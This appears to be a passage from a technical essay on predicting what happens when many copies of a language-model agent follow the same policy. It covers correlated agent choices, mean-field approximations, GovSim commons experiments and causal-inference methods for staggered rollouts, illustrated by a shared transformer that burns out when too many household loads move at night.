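Chong and colleagues had copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro play the Minority Game in groups of 11 and found a correlation of 0.16 to 0.25 between two copies' choices. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the correlation was close to zero. If household agents were as correlated as the Pro copies, the transformer would burn out on roughly a third of nights. The experiment was a pilot with one to three runs per setting, in a game where players can react to a shared history, so its results may not apply to household agents. The gap between the two models suggests that designers should measure the correlation for the model they will deploy.

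Much of this correlation probably comes from what the copies see. All the players saw which side had won the last three rounds, and the Pro copies tended to react in the same way. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) separates the sources more cleanly by having small language models answer many questions repeatedly. When every answer had its own random seed, Ali detected no tendency for answers to different questions to be right or wrong together. The tendency appeared when all the answers in one pass shared a seed or the same worked examples. Ali's test could have missed a small cluster of linked questions, but it supports treating separately seeded copies as independent once their inputs are fixed.

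A single sentence shown to every agent can lead nearly all of them to make the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a GPT model choose between two identical roads, each of which slows down as it fills. When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes, close to the ideal 60. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch. About 96% of the agents now took the same road, the average trip rose to 95 minutes, and the pattern lasted for 100 rounds. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction but did not converge on one road, while groups of people stayed close to an even split.

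Copies of a model also often give the same answer when they are rewarded for differing. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models open-ended questions such as "name any city". Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the instructions rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The rate for copies ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) likewise found that copies coordinate well when they need to match, but several open-weight models do badly when they need to differ.

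Copies of a model can agree often without being correlated, though. If a model picks Paris 90% of the time, two independent copies will both pick it 81% of the time. The problem there is the value of p, the probability that each copy picks Paris. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked the older model GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls. A designer who writes "move the load with probability one quarter" into a prompt may therefore get a fleet that never moves a load, or one whose agents all switch together when the wording changes.

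The same model described the 70/30 distribution correctly when asked. So the language model can choose the probability, and ordinary code can make the draw with a separate seed for each instance. Mori and Johnson recommend a similar approach. Leaving the draw to the model is less reliable, even when it is given a random number to use. Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number, which cut the correlation from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two Pro copies but left it at 0.21 in groups with three. Few of the agents' choices followed the number. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) proposes a prompting method to reduce the bias in models' coin flips, but making the draw in code avoids that bias altogether.

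Code can't remove correlation that comes from a shared change in the probability. If every copy reads the same forecast and raises p to 0.4, separate seeds won't prevent the transformer from overloading.

Buying agents from several companies may reduce shared errors less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Ross and colleagues also find that correlation rises with capability, but they find no significant effect of having the same developer, perhaps because they compared only seven models.

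Some measures of similarity exaggerate the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and that different prompting reliably increases variety. That is a fair criticism of a claim about creativity, but the similarity is still a problem for a fleet whose instances all get the same prompt.

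### Types, networks and shared states

Even with independent draws, an average can hide differences within the population. Suppose 900 households have a 1 kW load and move it with probability 0.1, while 100 have a 5 kW car charger and move it with probability 0.6. The average load is 1.4 kW and the average probability is 0.15, so a model of 1,000 average households predicts that 210 kW will move. The true average total is 90 + 300 = 390 kW, well above the 300 kW limit.

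The remedy is to track a separate distribution for each type. In *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) prove error rates for N agents divided into K types, with N_k agents in type k. If agents respond to the combined distribution of the whole population, the error is proportional to (1/N) × Σ_k √N_k. If they respond to each type's distribution separately, it is proportional to Σ_k 1/√N_k. For groups of 900 and 100, these expressions equal 0.04 and 0.13, before multiplying by constants, compared with 0.03 for 1,000 agents of a single type. Small groups add much more error in the second case because a few agents can greatly shift their own group's distribution.

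Splitting the population into more groups makes the members of each group more alike but leaves fewer of them to average over. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* treats the choice of groups as an optimization problem that balances the error from differences within groups against the error from small group sizes. In very large populations, the problem becomes closely related to K-means clustering, a standard way to group similar data points.

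The designer also has to run the types together, since they can affect each other. In the road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to only 5 of 20 agents. They measured imbalance as the average distance of a road's share from one half. The imbalance was 0.14, compared with the 0.09 expected from independent choices with the same average.

The average can mislead in networks where agents affect their neighbors more than everyone else. Suppose the thousand households are spread over ten cables, each serving 100 homes and able to carry 30 loads. With p = 0.25, the total is almost never above 300. But each cable has about a 10% chance of carrying more than 30 loads, so at least one is overloaded on about two nights out of three.

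Graphon models extend the mean field to networks. A graphon is a function that gives the strength of the connection between any two positions in a very large network. Each agent responds to its own average, weighted by these strengths, instead of one average for everybody. *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* (2026) proves finite-population error bounds for a related model in which agents have individual labels and share common noise. Graphons suit dense networks, where each agent is connected to a sizable fraction of the population. If a household shares its cable with only five others, there are too few households to average over, and simulating them individually is safer.

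A mean-field model also assumes that no single agent matters much. Suppose the households choose p = 0.22 and a company on the same transformer charges a 100 kW battery on a random half of nights. The load is about 220 kW when the battery is idle and 320 kW when it is charging. The transformer burns out on 47% of nights, even though the average load of 220 + 50 = 270 kW looks safe.

Major-minor models deal with this by modelling the influential agent individually and using a mean field for the rest. If we condition on the battery's actions, the usual 1/√N argument still applies to the households. The battery affects them much like common noise, but its owner may also react to them, so the model needs a policy for the owner as well.

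The transformer's condition raises a similar difficulty. If every household's state includes whether the transformer is intact, a burnout changes all thousand states at once, so they are no longer independent. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2023), in *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep one global state g for the whole population. The distribution of households follows the ordinary update for the current g, and a single random draw then determines the next g. They prove an error bound proportional to (√|X| + √|U|)/√N, where |X| and |U| are the numbers of individual states and actions. The number of global states doesn't affect this rate.

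Their proof requires the probabilities for the next global state to change smoothly with the population, which a sharp limit rules out. The designer can fix this by using B(p) as the probability that an intact transformer burns out tonight. For p = 0.25, the corrected model gives a 5% chance of a burnout within a year, the same as a simulation of every household. The best constant p for a whole year in this model is about 0.247, slightly lower than for one night, because a burnout also ends the savings on all later nights.

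### Finding the risky regions and simulating them

The following procedure, a suggestion rather than an established method, uses the cheap mean-field model to decide where a full simulation is worth its cost:

1. List the shared inputs, the types of agent, any very influential agents and the limits that matter, including local ones.
2. Run the mean-field model for many policies and many values of the shared inputs.
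3. For each result, divide the distance to the nearest limit by the standard deviation, using the measured ρ and the size of the group that shares the limit.
4. Mark a policy as risky if this distance is below about five standard deviations, or if a slightly different starting point leads somewhere else.
5. Simulate individual agents for the risky policies, with the real policy code and the real shared inputs.
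6. Simulate a few of the policies that looked safe as well. If their results vary more than predicted, the list of shared inputs is probably incomplete.

Suppose the designer tries 101 values of p for the transformer, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Values above 0.30 fail in the mean-field model. With independent agents, only the seven values from 0.24 to 0.30 need a full simulation. If ρ is 0.01, this range starts at about 0.13 and contains 18 values.

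By the 3/R rule of thumb, showing that burnouts happen on fewer than one night in 7,000 takes about 21,000 simulated nights without a burnout. Those nights must also include fresh draws of the shared inputs, because 21,000 runs with the same weather and the same message test only one value of Z.

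## Language-model agents reasoning about what everyone would do

All the methods so far need a simulator or a set of equations. An agent built on a language model might need neither, because it could reason in words about what would happen if every agent did the same. For "always move the load", it would only have to work out that a thousand loads are more than 300. An agent that could do this reliably could also handle situations its designer never thought to simulate.

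### GovSim

Much of the evidence comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all running the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch. The program removes all the catches at once and announces them, and the agents then discuss what to do. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can catch anything more. A run lasts at most 12 months, and each agent's instructions are to maximize its long-run income. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

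Suppose the lake holds h tons and each agent catches x. The h − 5x tons that remain double to 2(h − 5x), so the stock doesn't shrink as long as

2(h − 5x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h/10.

Each agent can therefore take a tenth of the stock, or 10 tons when the lake is full. Over 12 months this adds up to 120 tons per agent. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get an average of 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

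Most models Piatti and colleagues tested did little better than 20. Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku usually exhausted the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, surviving an average of 9.3 months across the three versions and the full 12 months in 53% of runs.

### The universalization experiment

Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents failed to foresee the combined effect of their catches, so they added a sentence to each agent's memory to warn that the fish population would shrink the next month if everyone caught more than a stated number of tons. This raised average survival by 4 months and each agent's total harvest by 29 units. Efficiency, which is the harvest as a share of the possible 120 units, therefore rose by 24 percentage points. These averages leave out two cases where survival was already at its maximum.

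The sentence included the sustainable limit, which the program calculated from the current stock. The experiment therefore tested whether agents use the result of universalizing when they are given it, not whether they can work it out. The paper formally defines the limit as the group's total, which is 50 tons for a full lake, but its sample prompt for the factories uses 10, so the agents apparently received the limit for a single agent.

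The sentence also covers only the next month. Suppose the stock has fallen to 60 tons. If all the agents take the stated limit of 6 tons, the stock will stay at 60 indefinitely. If they each took 2 tons for one month, the remaining 50 would double to 100, and each could take 10 tons a month from then on. This may be one reason Llama-3-70B agents given the sentence kept the stock from collapsing for 12 months but caught only 79 tons each.

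Giving agents the limit didn't always help. Llama-3-70B agents given the sentence lasted 12 months in the lake and river versions but only one month in the pasture version, although the arithmetic is the same in all three. Claude 3 Haiku agents averaged 12 months with the lake, 10.4 with the pasture and 2.2 with the river.

All five agents had the sentence, so the experiment is weak evidence about groups in which only some agents do. In a separate test without the sentence, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and instructed it to care only about its own profit. Average survival was 6.6 months, compared with 9.3 in the ordinary game, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66 units to 35.

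### Can the models calculate the limit?

Piatti and colleagues also gave the models four written tests of 150 questions each, then checked how well the scores predicted survival in the full simulation.

| What the model had to do | Variation in survival explained |
|---|---|
| Work out how the resource changes | 69% |
| Choose a sustainable harvest with no group discussion | 92% |
| Calculate the limit, assuming everyone harvests equally | 76% |
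| Calculate the limit after forming its own belief about the others | 82% |

The third test is the closest to a universalized estimate because its setup includes the assumption that everyone acts alike. In the fourth test, the model has to come up with that assumption or a better one.

These correlations don't prove that models sustain the lake because they can calculate the limit. Stronger models tend to do better at most tasks, so general ability could explain both results. Most of the models also sustained the lake for less than two months, so a few strong ones determine much of the fit.

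No model chose a sustainable harvest in more than 30% of the questions in the second test. Some of the same models did much better in the full game, where the agents could talk. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for four of the stronger models, overuse rose by 22%. Groups seem to have often agreed on a safe limit through conversation, even when their members would not have chosen one alone. But the first discussion comes after the first harvest, which is too late if the agents have already emptied the lake.

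### The 2025 reproduction

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake version with three runs per setup; the original used five. The table shows average survival in months.

| Model | Original, no sentence | Original, with sentence | Reproduction, no sentence | Reproduction, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
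| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The main finding held up. Most of the models that failed without the sentence succeeded with it, though it did not help the weakest ones. Several gains were larger than in the original, but with so few runs the difference may be chance.

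Curvo and colleagues also tested models that the original study had not. With the sentence, GPT-4o-mini's agents lasted 12 months instead of one, and their harvest rose from 20 tons per agent to the full 120. DeepSeek-V3's agents lasted 12 months without the sentence and caught 119.4 tons each, so they must have found the limit almost exactly, either individually or by talking to each other.

In mixed groups, a majority that understood the limit could sometimes make up for a minority that didn't. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent kept the lake from collapsing for 12 months in every run. The GPT-4o-mini agent took too much at first, then cut back after the others explained the problem. With two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed in the first month.

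### Removing the hint and the discussion

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether agents can work out a sustainable harvest. They ran GovSim without the universalization sentence or any communication. The agents were copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with thinking mode off, and they could see one another's past harvests. Yuan and colleagues ran 50 games of each version and compared several prompts that told the agents how to reason.

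| How each agent reasons | Average survival (rounds) | Total harvest of all five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for its own most useful action | 3.2 | 155 |
| Predicts the others and responds | 3.9 | 207 |
| Predicts the others, with added instructions about the task and roles | 4.7 | 247 |
| Works out a division for the whole group | 10.2 | 400 |

The maximum survival is 12 rounds, and taking the sustainable limit throughout would yield 600 units in total.

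Predicting what the others would do helped little because an agent that expects them to harvest heavily has a reason to take its share first. A universalized estimate avoids this problem because the agent chooses one plan for everyone and so has to consider what that plan would do to the lake.

The last prompt, which Yuan and colleagues designed, comes close to universalization. It tells the agents that they all see the same situation and reason alike, so a rule based on that situation should lead them to the same division. It includes no harvest limit. The agents in the third row had the same instructions about the task and roles but used them to predict what the others would do and then respond, which gave much worse results.

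Agents that agree to divide a resource equally can still exhaust it if they divide the wrong amount. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part of their prompt about roles, average survival fell to 7 rounds. They explain that the agents then divided the full stock instead of the amount that would grow back. If the lake is full, each agent takes 20 tons and nothing is left.

These results show that a fairly small 2026 model can often find a sustainable harvest by reasoning in words if the prompt asks for a plan for the whole group, but it is still far from dependable. With the best prompt, the fish survived for nearly all 12 rounds but the pasture for fewer than nine, even though both require the same calculation.

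### Newer models and more reasoning

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which four copies of one model each manage a household's electricity and draw on a shared reserve of up to 60 kWh. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full and, like the lake, doesn't refill by itself once empty. The prompt instructs each agent to keep its own electricity running and includes a warning that heavy use of the reserve can reduce future capacity for the whole group. The agents can't communicate or see what the others have taken.

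The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 over 24 rounds, with ten runs per model in each condition. After using their own solar surplus, the four households together needed another 11 kWh per round. All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill at least that fast. When it could refill by at most 9.2 kWh per round, the models drained it almost completely in 29 of the 30 runs.

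The agents could have avoided this by reducing flexible demand or contributing some of their daytime surplus. To check, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote a program to search for one simple rule that all four households could follow, with fixed fractions to contribute, cut back and request. The best rule kept the reserve at or above the level where it refills fastest. Three families of language models had failed to find a safe common policy like this one, which took only a short search in code.

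In a second calculation, each household looked after only its own service, and the reserve still survived as long as households gave enough weight to later rounds, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. The language models behaved more like households that cared too little about the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could all produce this pattern.

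They also repeated the scarcest condition with a higher reasoning setting, which clearly helped only one of the three models. Gemini's average shortfall below the level where the reserve refills fastest dropped from 46% to 10%. GPT's went from 39% to 46%, a difference that could be chance, and Grok's stayed at 58%. Two of the three models are small and inexpensive, so larger ones might do better.

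Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, found something similar in a game that resembles GovSim but is adapted from a laboratory experiment with human players. Four agents share a $120 pool without communicating, and the pool doubles each round up to a maximum of $120. When all four had equal power, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B lasted 12 rounds in every run. The sixth model in the main comparison, o4-mini, lasted 12 rounds in only 40% of runs, even though it is a reasoning model. The game is easier than GovSim in one respect, because every agent also earns money from what remains in the pool and so gains less by taking more.

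Borah separately tested whether the models could find a sustainable share. GPT-4o-mini answered all 50 questions correctly, so it evidently knew the limit, but it still exceeded it when its role made that easy. In a version where one agent moves last and may take everything the others leave, GPT-4o-mini groups collapsed in the first round, with the powerful agent taking 96% of the remainder on average. GPT-5 groups lasted only 3.8 rounds in that version.

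### Better prediction or a cue to cooperate?

The gains that Piatti and colleagues found have two plausible explanations. The agents may have learned from the sentence about a consequence they had failed to predict, or they may have taken it as a cue to cooperate, since it mentions everyone's behavior and a harm to the lake. As with the adults in Levine and colleagues' fishing story, an agent could understand the consequences and still need a reason to care about them.

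GPT-4o's results favor the explanation that the sentence helps agents predict better. Without the sentence, its agents already kept the fish population from collapsing, but they were too cautious and caught only 71 tons each, compared with 117 with it. An appeal for restraint would hardly make agents catch more, but cautious agents can catch more if they know exactly how much is safe to take.

The GPT-4o-mini agents in the reproduction also don't seem greedy. Without the sentence, each of the five ended up with exactly 20 tons, which emptied the lake. They seem to have made the same mistake as Yuan and colleagues' agents, dividing the stock instead of its growth.

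Bad arithmetic may not fully explain the failures in the lake version. Curvo and colleagues created a version they describe as mathematically equivalent, in which agents share a house and must remove trash before it becomes unlivable. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models lasted 12 months in this version without a hint. If they were simply bad at the arithmetic, they should have failed here too. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models treat avoiding a loss differently from pursuing a gain, and they noticed agents proposing to take turns, as people do with chores. However, a careless answer may be less dangerous in the house, because an agent that picks too large a number just removes more trash, while the same mistake would empty the lake.

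Overall, better prediction is probably the main reason for the gains in the lake version, at least for the GPT models. The experiment can't settle the question because its sentence always combined the limit with a reference to what everyone does. A follow-up could separate them by giving different groups different messages:

| Message to every agent | If agents mainly lack the prediction | If agents mainly need a cue to cooperate |
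|---|---|---|
| A full lake shrinks if the total catch is above 50 tons | Large gain | Small gain |
| Please protect the lake for everyone's sake | Small gain | Large gain |
| Both sentences | Large gain | Large gain |

A request to protect the lake might also prompt a capable model to do the calculation. To test this, the agents should write down a forecast of next month's stock before choosing their catch. If the request improves survival without making the forecasts more accurate, it works as a cue rather than by prompting the calculation.

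To test whether agents can predict the outcome or are only copying the stated limit, an experimenter could give another group the original sentence with a false limit of 5 tons each. Agents that copy the number would catch 5 tons, while agents that understand the lake would realize they can catch 10.

### Combining a language model with a simulator

A designer can combine a language model with simulation code. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) do this in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, which models farmers who irrigate and fish in the Amu Darya river basin. A language model reads a written description of the basin and identifies the games the farmers are playing, such as neighbors competing for water. Ordinary code then simulates the river, crops and fish. In one design, an expert corrects the games and a standard solver finds the equilibria.

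Shi and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to identify the games, and in repeated runs it found the two they wanted. But different ways of combining language models with simulation produced very different collective behavior. A designer who uses such a system to estimate the effect of universal adoption should therefore compare more than one setup.

For the transformer, a language model could read the equipment manual, find the limit of 300 loads and write the rules of the simulation. Code could then run the policy for all thousand households. This would be safer than relying on an agent's reasoning in words, because the household problem is harder than GovSim. Five agents in GovSim can each take exactly a tenth of the fish, but a household can't move three tenths of a load, so the agents would have to take turns or randomize. An agent that divided 300 by 1,000 would choose a probability of 0.30,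 which is unsafe.

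## Testing an estimate of full adoption against data from partial adoption

A designer can check an estimate of full adoption against real data while only some households use the agent. Companies often release software in stages anyway, so these data may cost little to collect. But because they come from a period with few users, they test the estimate only indirectly.

Statisticians know the quantity of interest as the total treatment effect. The "treatment" is whatever some people get and others don't, which here is an agent that moves the household's load. Write Y_i(all) for household i's outcome if every household has the agent and Y_i(none) for its outcome if no household does. Then

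total treatment effect = (1/N) × Σ_i [Y_i(all) − Y_i(none)].

For the transformer, this effect is −9. Multiplying it by N gives the universalized estimate of −9,000, provided that W is the sum of the households' outcomes and the baseline is that nobody moves a load. *Linear estimation of global average treatment effects* (2022) explains that the effect is hard to measure because an experiment that treats only some people never shows anyone's outcome when everyone is treated or when no one is.

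### Why comparing users with non-users misses it

An ordinary randomized trial would give the agent to some households at random and compare their average outcome with everyone else's.

| Households with the agent | Average for users | Average for non-users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 300 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 400 | −9 | −10 | +1 |
| 999 | −9 | −10 | +1 |

The trial measures a benefit of 1 unit at every level of adoption, even on the night the transformer burns out, because the burnout hurts both groups equally. The comparison is valid only if one household's treatment doesn't affect other households' outcomes.

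*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) uses college subsidies to illustrate the same problem. A trial that subsidizes a few students hardly changes the number of graduates, so a degree raises wages as much as before. If every student got the subsidy, more would enroll, graduates would be less scarce, and a degree would raise wages less. The paper cites an analysis in which ignoring this effect makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

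Ignoring interactions can also reverse the sign of an estimate. Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, reanalyzed two field experiments, with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants, in a service where providers such as drivers share customers. In the larger experiment, a method that ignored interactions estimated a small fall in the main decision metric, which could have been due to chance. Two methods that allowed for interactions estimated a statistically significant rise, which is undesirable for this metric.

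### Fitting a curve to a staggered rollout

In a staggered rollout, a company gives the treatment to a growing share of people and measures outcomes at each stage. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, use the example of LinkedIn releasing a feature to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of users over five days. Their method fits a curve through the averages and extends it to 100%. It makes these assumptions:

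- Each person's outcome depends on their own treatment and that of certain neighbors. The experimenter doesn't need to know who the neighbors are.
- The outcome is a sum of effects from groups of at most β treated people. If β is 1, each treated neighbor adds a fixed amount. If β is 2, pairs can have an extra effect together. The experimenter has to know β.
- The experimenter picks people at random, and anyone who gets the treatment keeps it.
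- The network and the effects stay the same throughout, and measurement errors are independent and average out to zero.

Suppose each person independently gets the treatment with probability x. All k members of a group are then treated with probability x^k, so the group adds its effect times x^k to the expected average outcome F(x). If groups have at most β people, F(x) is a polynomial of degree at most β, and its values at β + 1 different treatment probabilities determine it completely. The total treatment effect is F(1) − F(0).

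Let x_t be the treated share at stage t and Ȳ_t the average outcome measured there. The estimator is

Σ_t [ℓ_t(1) − ℓ_t(0)] × Ȳ_t, where ℓ_t(x) = Π_{s≠t} (x − x_s)/(x_t − x_s).

Each ℓ_t is a polynomial that equals 1 at its own stage and 0 at all the others, so the weighted sum passes through every measurement.

The method works well for the earlier case in which the saving falls as more loads move. Ignore burnouts for now, and suppose each of n moved loads saves 1 − n/250 units. This is a case with β = 2, because each pair of moved loads reduces the total a little. With nobody, 10% and 20% of households using the agent, the average outcomes per household are 0, 0.06 and 0.04. The formula gives these stages weights of 35, −80 and 45, so the estimate is

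35 × 0 − 80 × 0.06 + 45 × 0.04 = −3.

This is correct, since each household loses 3 units when all thousand loads move. The curve predicts that loss even though every user so far has gained. An ordinary comparison of users with non-users at 20% adoption would show users 0.2 units ahead.

The large weights also magnify measurement error. The table assumes that the rollout rises to 20% in equal steps and that each average has an independent standard error of 0.01.

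| β | Measurements needed | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 |

When the degree is unknown, Cortez and colleagues recommend erring towards a low one, which keeps the error small but can bias the result. Here, a straight line through the measurements at 0% and 20% predicts a gain of 0.2 units at full adoption instead of a loss of 3. Their guarantees are also most useful when each person has few neighbors, but in the example all thousand households share one transformer.

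### Small perturbations in a market

Wager and Xu's method avoids large changes. They consider a platform that pays freelance suppliers, such as drivers, and wants to know how many more would work if it paid everyone more. Raising the pay of only a few drivers would overestimate this number, because if everyone's pay rose, more drivers would compete for the same customers and each would get less work.

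The platform instead adds a small amount to the pay of a random half of the suppliers and subtracts it from the pay of the other half. Total supply hardly changes, so comparing the halves shows how one supplier responds when the market stays the same. Call this marginal response Δ. A mean-field model then converts it into the response to a raise for everyone:

true response = Δ / (1 + (pΔ/μ) × E)

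Here p is the current pay, μ is the share of suppliers who are working, and E is the percentage by which each supplier's work falls when demand per supplier falls by 1%. Suppose p is 20, μ is 40%, and one extra unit of pay would bring in another 2% of the suppliers offered it if nobody else got it (Δ = 0.02). Then pΔ/μ is 1. If E is 0.5, a raise of one unit for everyone brings in only another 1.3% of suppliers.

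In a simulation, a platform that started with a payment of 30 and repeatedly adjusted it in this way soon settled near the best value, about 17. An electricity company could likewise vary the night price slightly from one household to the next to study households whose interest in shifting their electricity use depends on what others do.

The method requires smooth responses, and the platform must know how the market divides work among suppliers. It gives only the slope at the current payment, so a designer who wants to know about a distant point such as full adoption has to move towards it in steps and measure again at each one.

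### Using changes over time

When people affect one another, a treatment's effects can take several days to spread. Shirani and Bayati (2023), in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*, use this delay to learn how the effects spread without mapping the network. In a simple version, the average outcome follows

next average = (a + cπ) + (b + dπ) × current average,

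where π is the share of people treated. The experimenter treats one share for a while and then a different one. Within each period the equation is a straight line, and comparing the two lines gives a, b, c and d. The experimenter then runs the equation forward with π = 1 and again with π = 0, and subtracts.

This was one of the two methods in Tan and colleagues' reanalysis that allowed for interactions. The other used data on which providers shared customers. The two methods agreed on the direction of all six effects (three metrics in each of two experiments). That is encouraging, but Tan and colleagues had no true value to compare the estimates with, so both methods could be wrong in the same way.

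*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) extends the method to platforms where nobody knows which accounts are human. The extended method needs only the probability that each account is human, and it recovered the effect on humans in a simulation where language models played both the human and the AI users.

In a later paper, *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) show that the approach can fail if outcomes have a strong trend of their own or if the treatment changes how people influence one another. The rule that links one day to the next must also be continuous and stay the same at every level of adoption.

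### What happens when every driver follows the same app

The effect of navigation apps changes with how many drivers use them. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers following one service's recommendations from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with ten runs at each step. The other drivers followed the fastest route, with random deviations.

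In heavy traffic, full adoption reduced the number of road segments in use by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. As adoption rose, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first in all three cities. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19–22%. In Rome, four of the six services eventually raised emissions above their level with no navigation service.

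| Service in Rome | Share of drivers with the lowest emissions | Rise over no adoption, past a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | 9.1% |
| Mapbox | 40% | 4.6% |
| Google Maps | 40% | 2.2% |
| TomTom Fastest | 40% | 0.5% |

A city that studied Bing Maps only up to 20% adoption would have seen emissions fall and might have encouraged everyone to use it. TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for each driver's fuel use, followed much the same pattern as the other services, with its benefits in Rome peaking at 70% adoption.

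Cornacchia and colleagues found a likely reason using an artificial grid of streets. When all the cars traveled between the same two points, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer roads. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the benefit leveled off because the best routes met at the same intersections.

The trips came from GPS records of real cars, and the researchers corrected the road maps by hand. However, the main text does not compare the simulated traffic or emissions with measurements, so the turning points in the table are predictions that nobody has confirmed on the road. Cornacchia and colleagues explain that a road experiment would be difficult because a provider can track only its own users, traffic conditions never repeat exactly, and drivers would have to consent.

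The researchers think the real effects are probably larger, since apps and drivers keep adapting to each other. It also seems possible that the real effects are smaller, because the simulated services chose routes from typical traffic conditions, whereas a live service can steer drivers around a jam that its own advice has caused.

### Why the curve fails on the transformer

Emissions in Rome change gradually, so a rollout that reached 50% or 60% would probably reveal the turning point. With the transformer, partial adoption gives no such warning. Suppose the saving is always 1 unit and the designer releases the policy "always move the load" in stages.

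| Share of households | Loads moved | Average outcome per household |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.20 |
| 100%, predicted by the curve | 1,000 | +1 |
| 100%, actual | 1,000 | −9 |

The four measurements lie exactly on a straight line, and the estimator by Cortez and colleagues returns that line whether the designer sets β to 1, 2 or 3. More precise measurements would make the designer more confident in the wrong answer. Testing the curve by predicting the next stage doesn't reveal the error either, because the data from 5% and 10% adoption predict the result at 20% perfectly.

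Cortez and colleagues say that their low-degree assumption generally rules out thresholds. A burnout takes 301 loads running together, so β would have to be at least 301, and the rollout would need at least 302 measurements. If all of those measurements were taken with 300 or fewer loads running, no statistical method could use them to distinguish a transformer that fails at 301 loads from one that never fails, because both produce identical data up to 300.

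A designer who knows how much harm a burnout does, but not where the limit is, can therefore say only that the effect of full adoption is either −9 or +1 per household. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) similarly notes that when few neighborhoods have high adoption, methods that report a range instead of a single number can produce a wide range, which reflects a real lack of information.

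Releasing the agent gradually doesn't necessarily prevent the damage. If the designer keeps doubling the share of users, the next step after 20% is 40%, which burns out the transformer.

### Adding the capacity limit

The designer can correct the prediction by extrapolating the load instead of the households' outcomes. The load does rise in a straight line, from 50 kW to 100 kW to 200 kW, so the forecast for full adoption is 1,000 kW. According to the manual, the limit is 300 kW, so the designer can predict a burnout and a total of −9,000. This prediction combines the load data with engineering knowledge of how load affects the transformer. Gunter and colleagues' cruise-control study succeeded in a similar way, by measuring how single cars respond and then calculating what a line of them would do.

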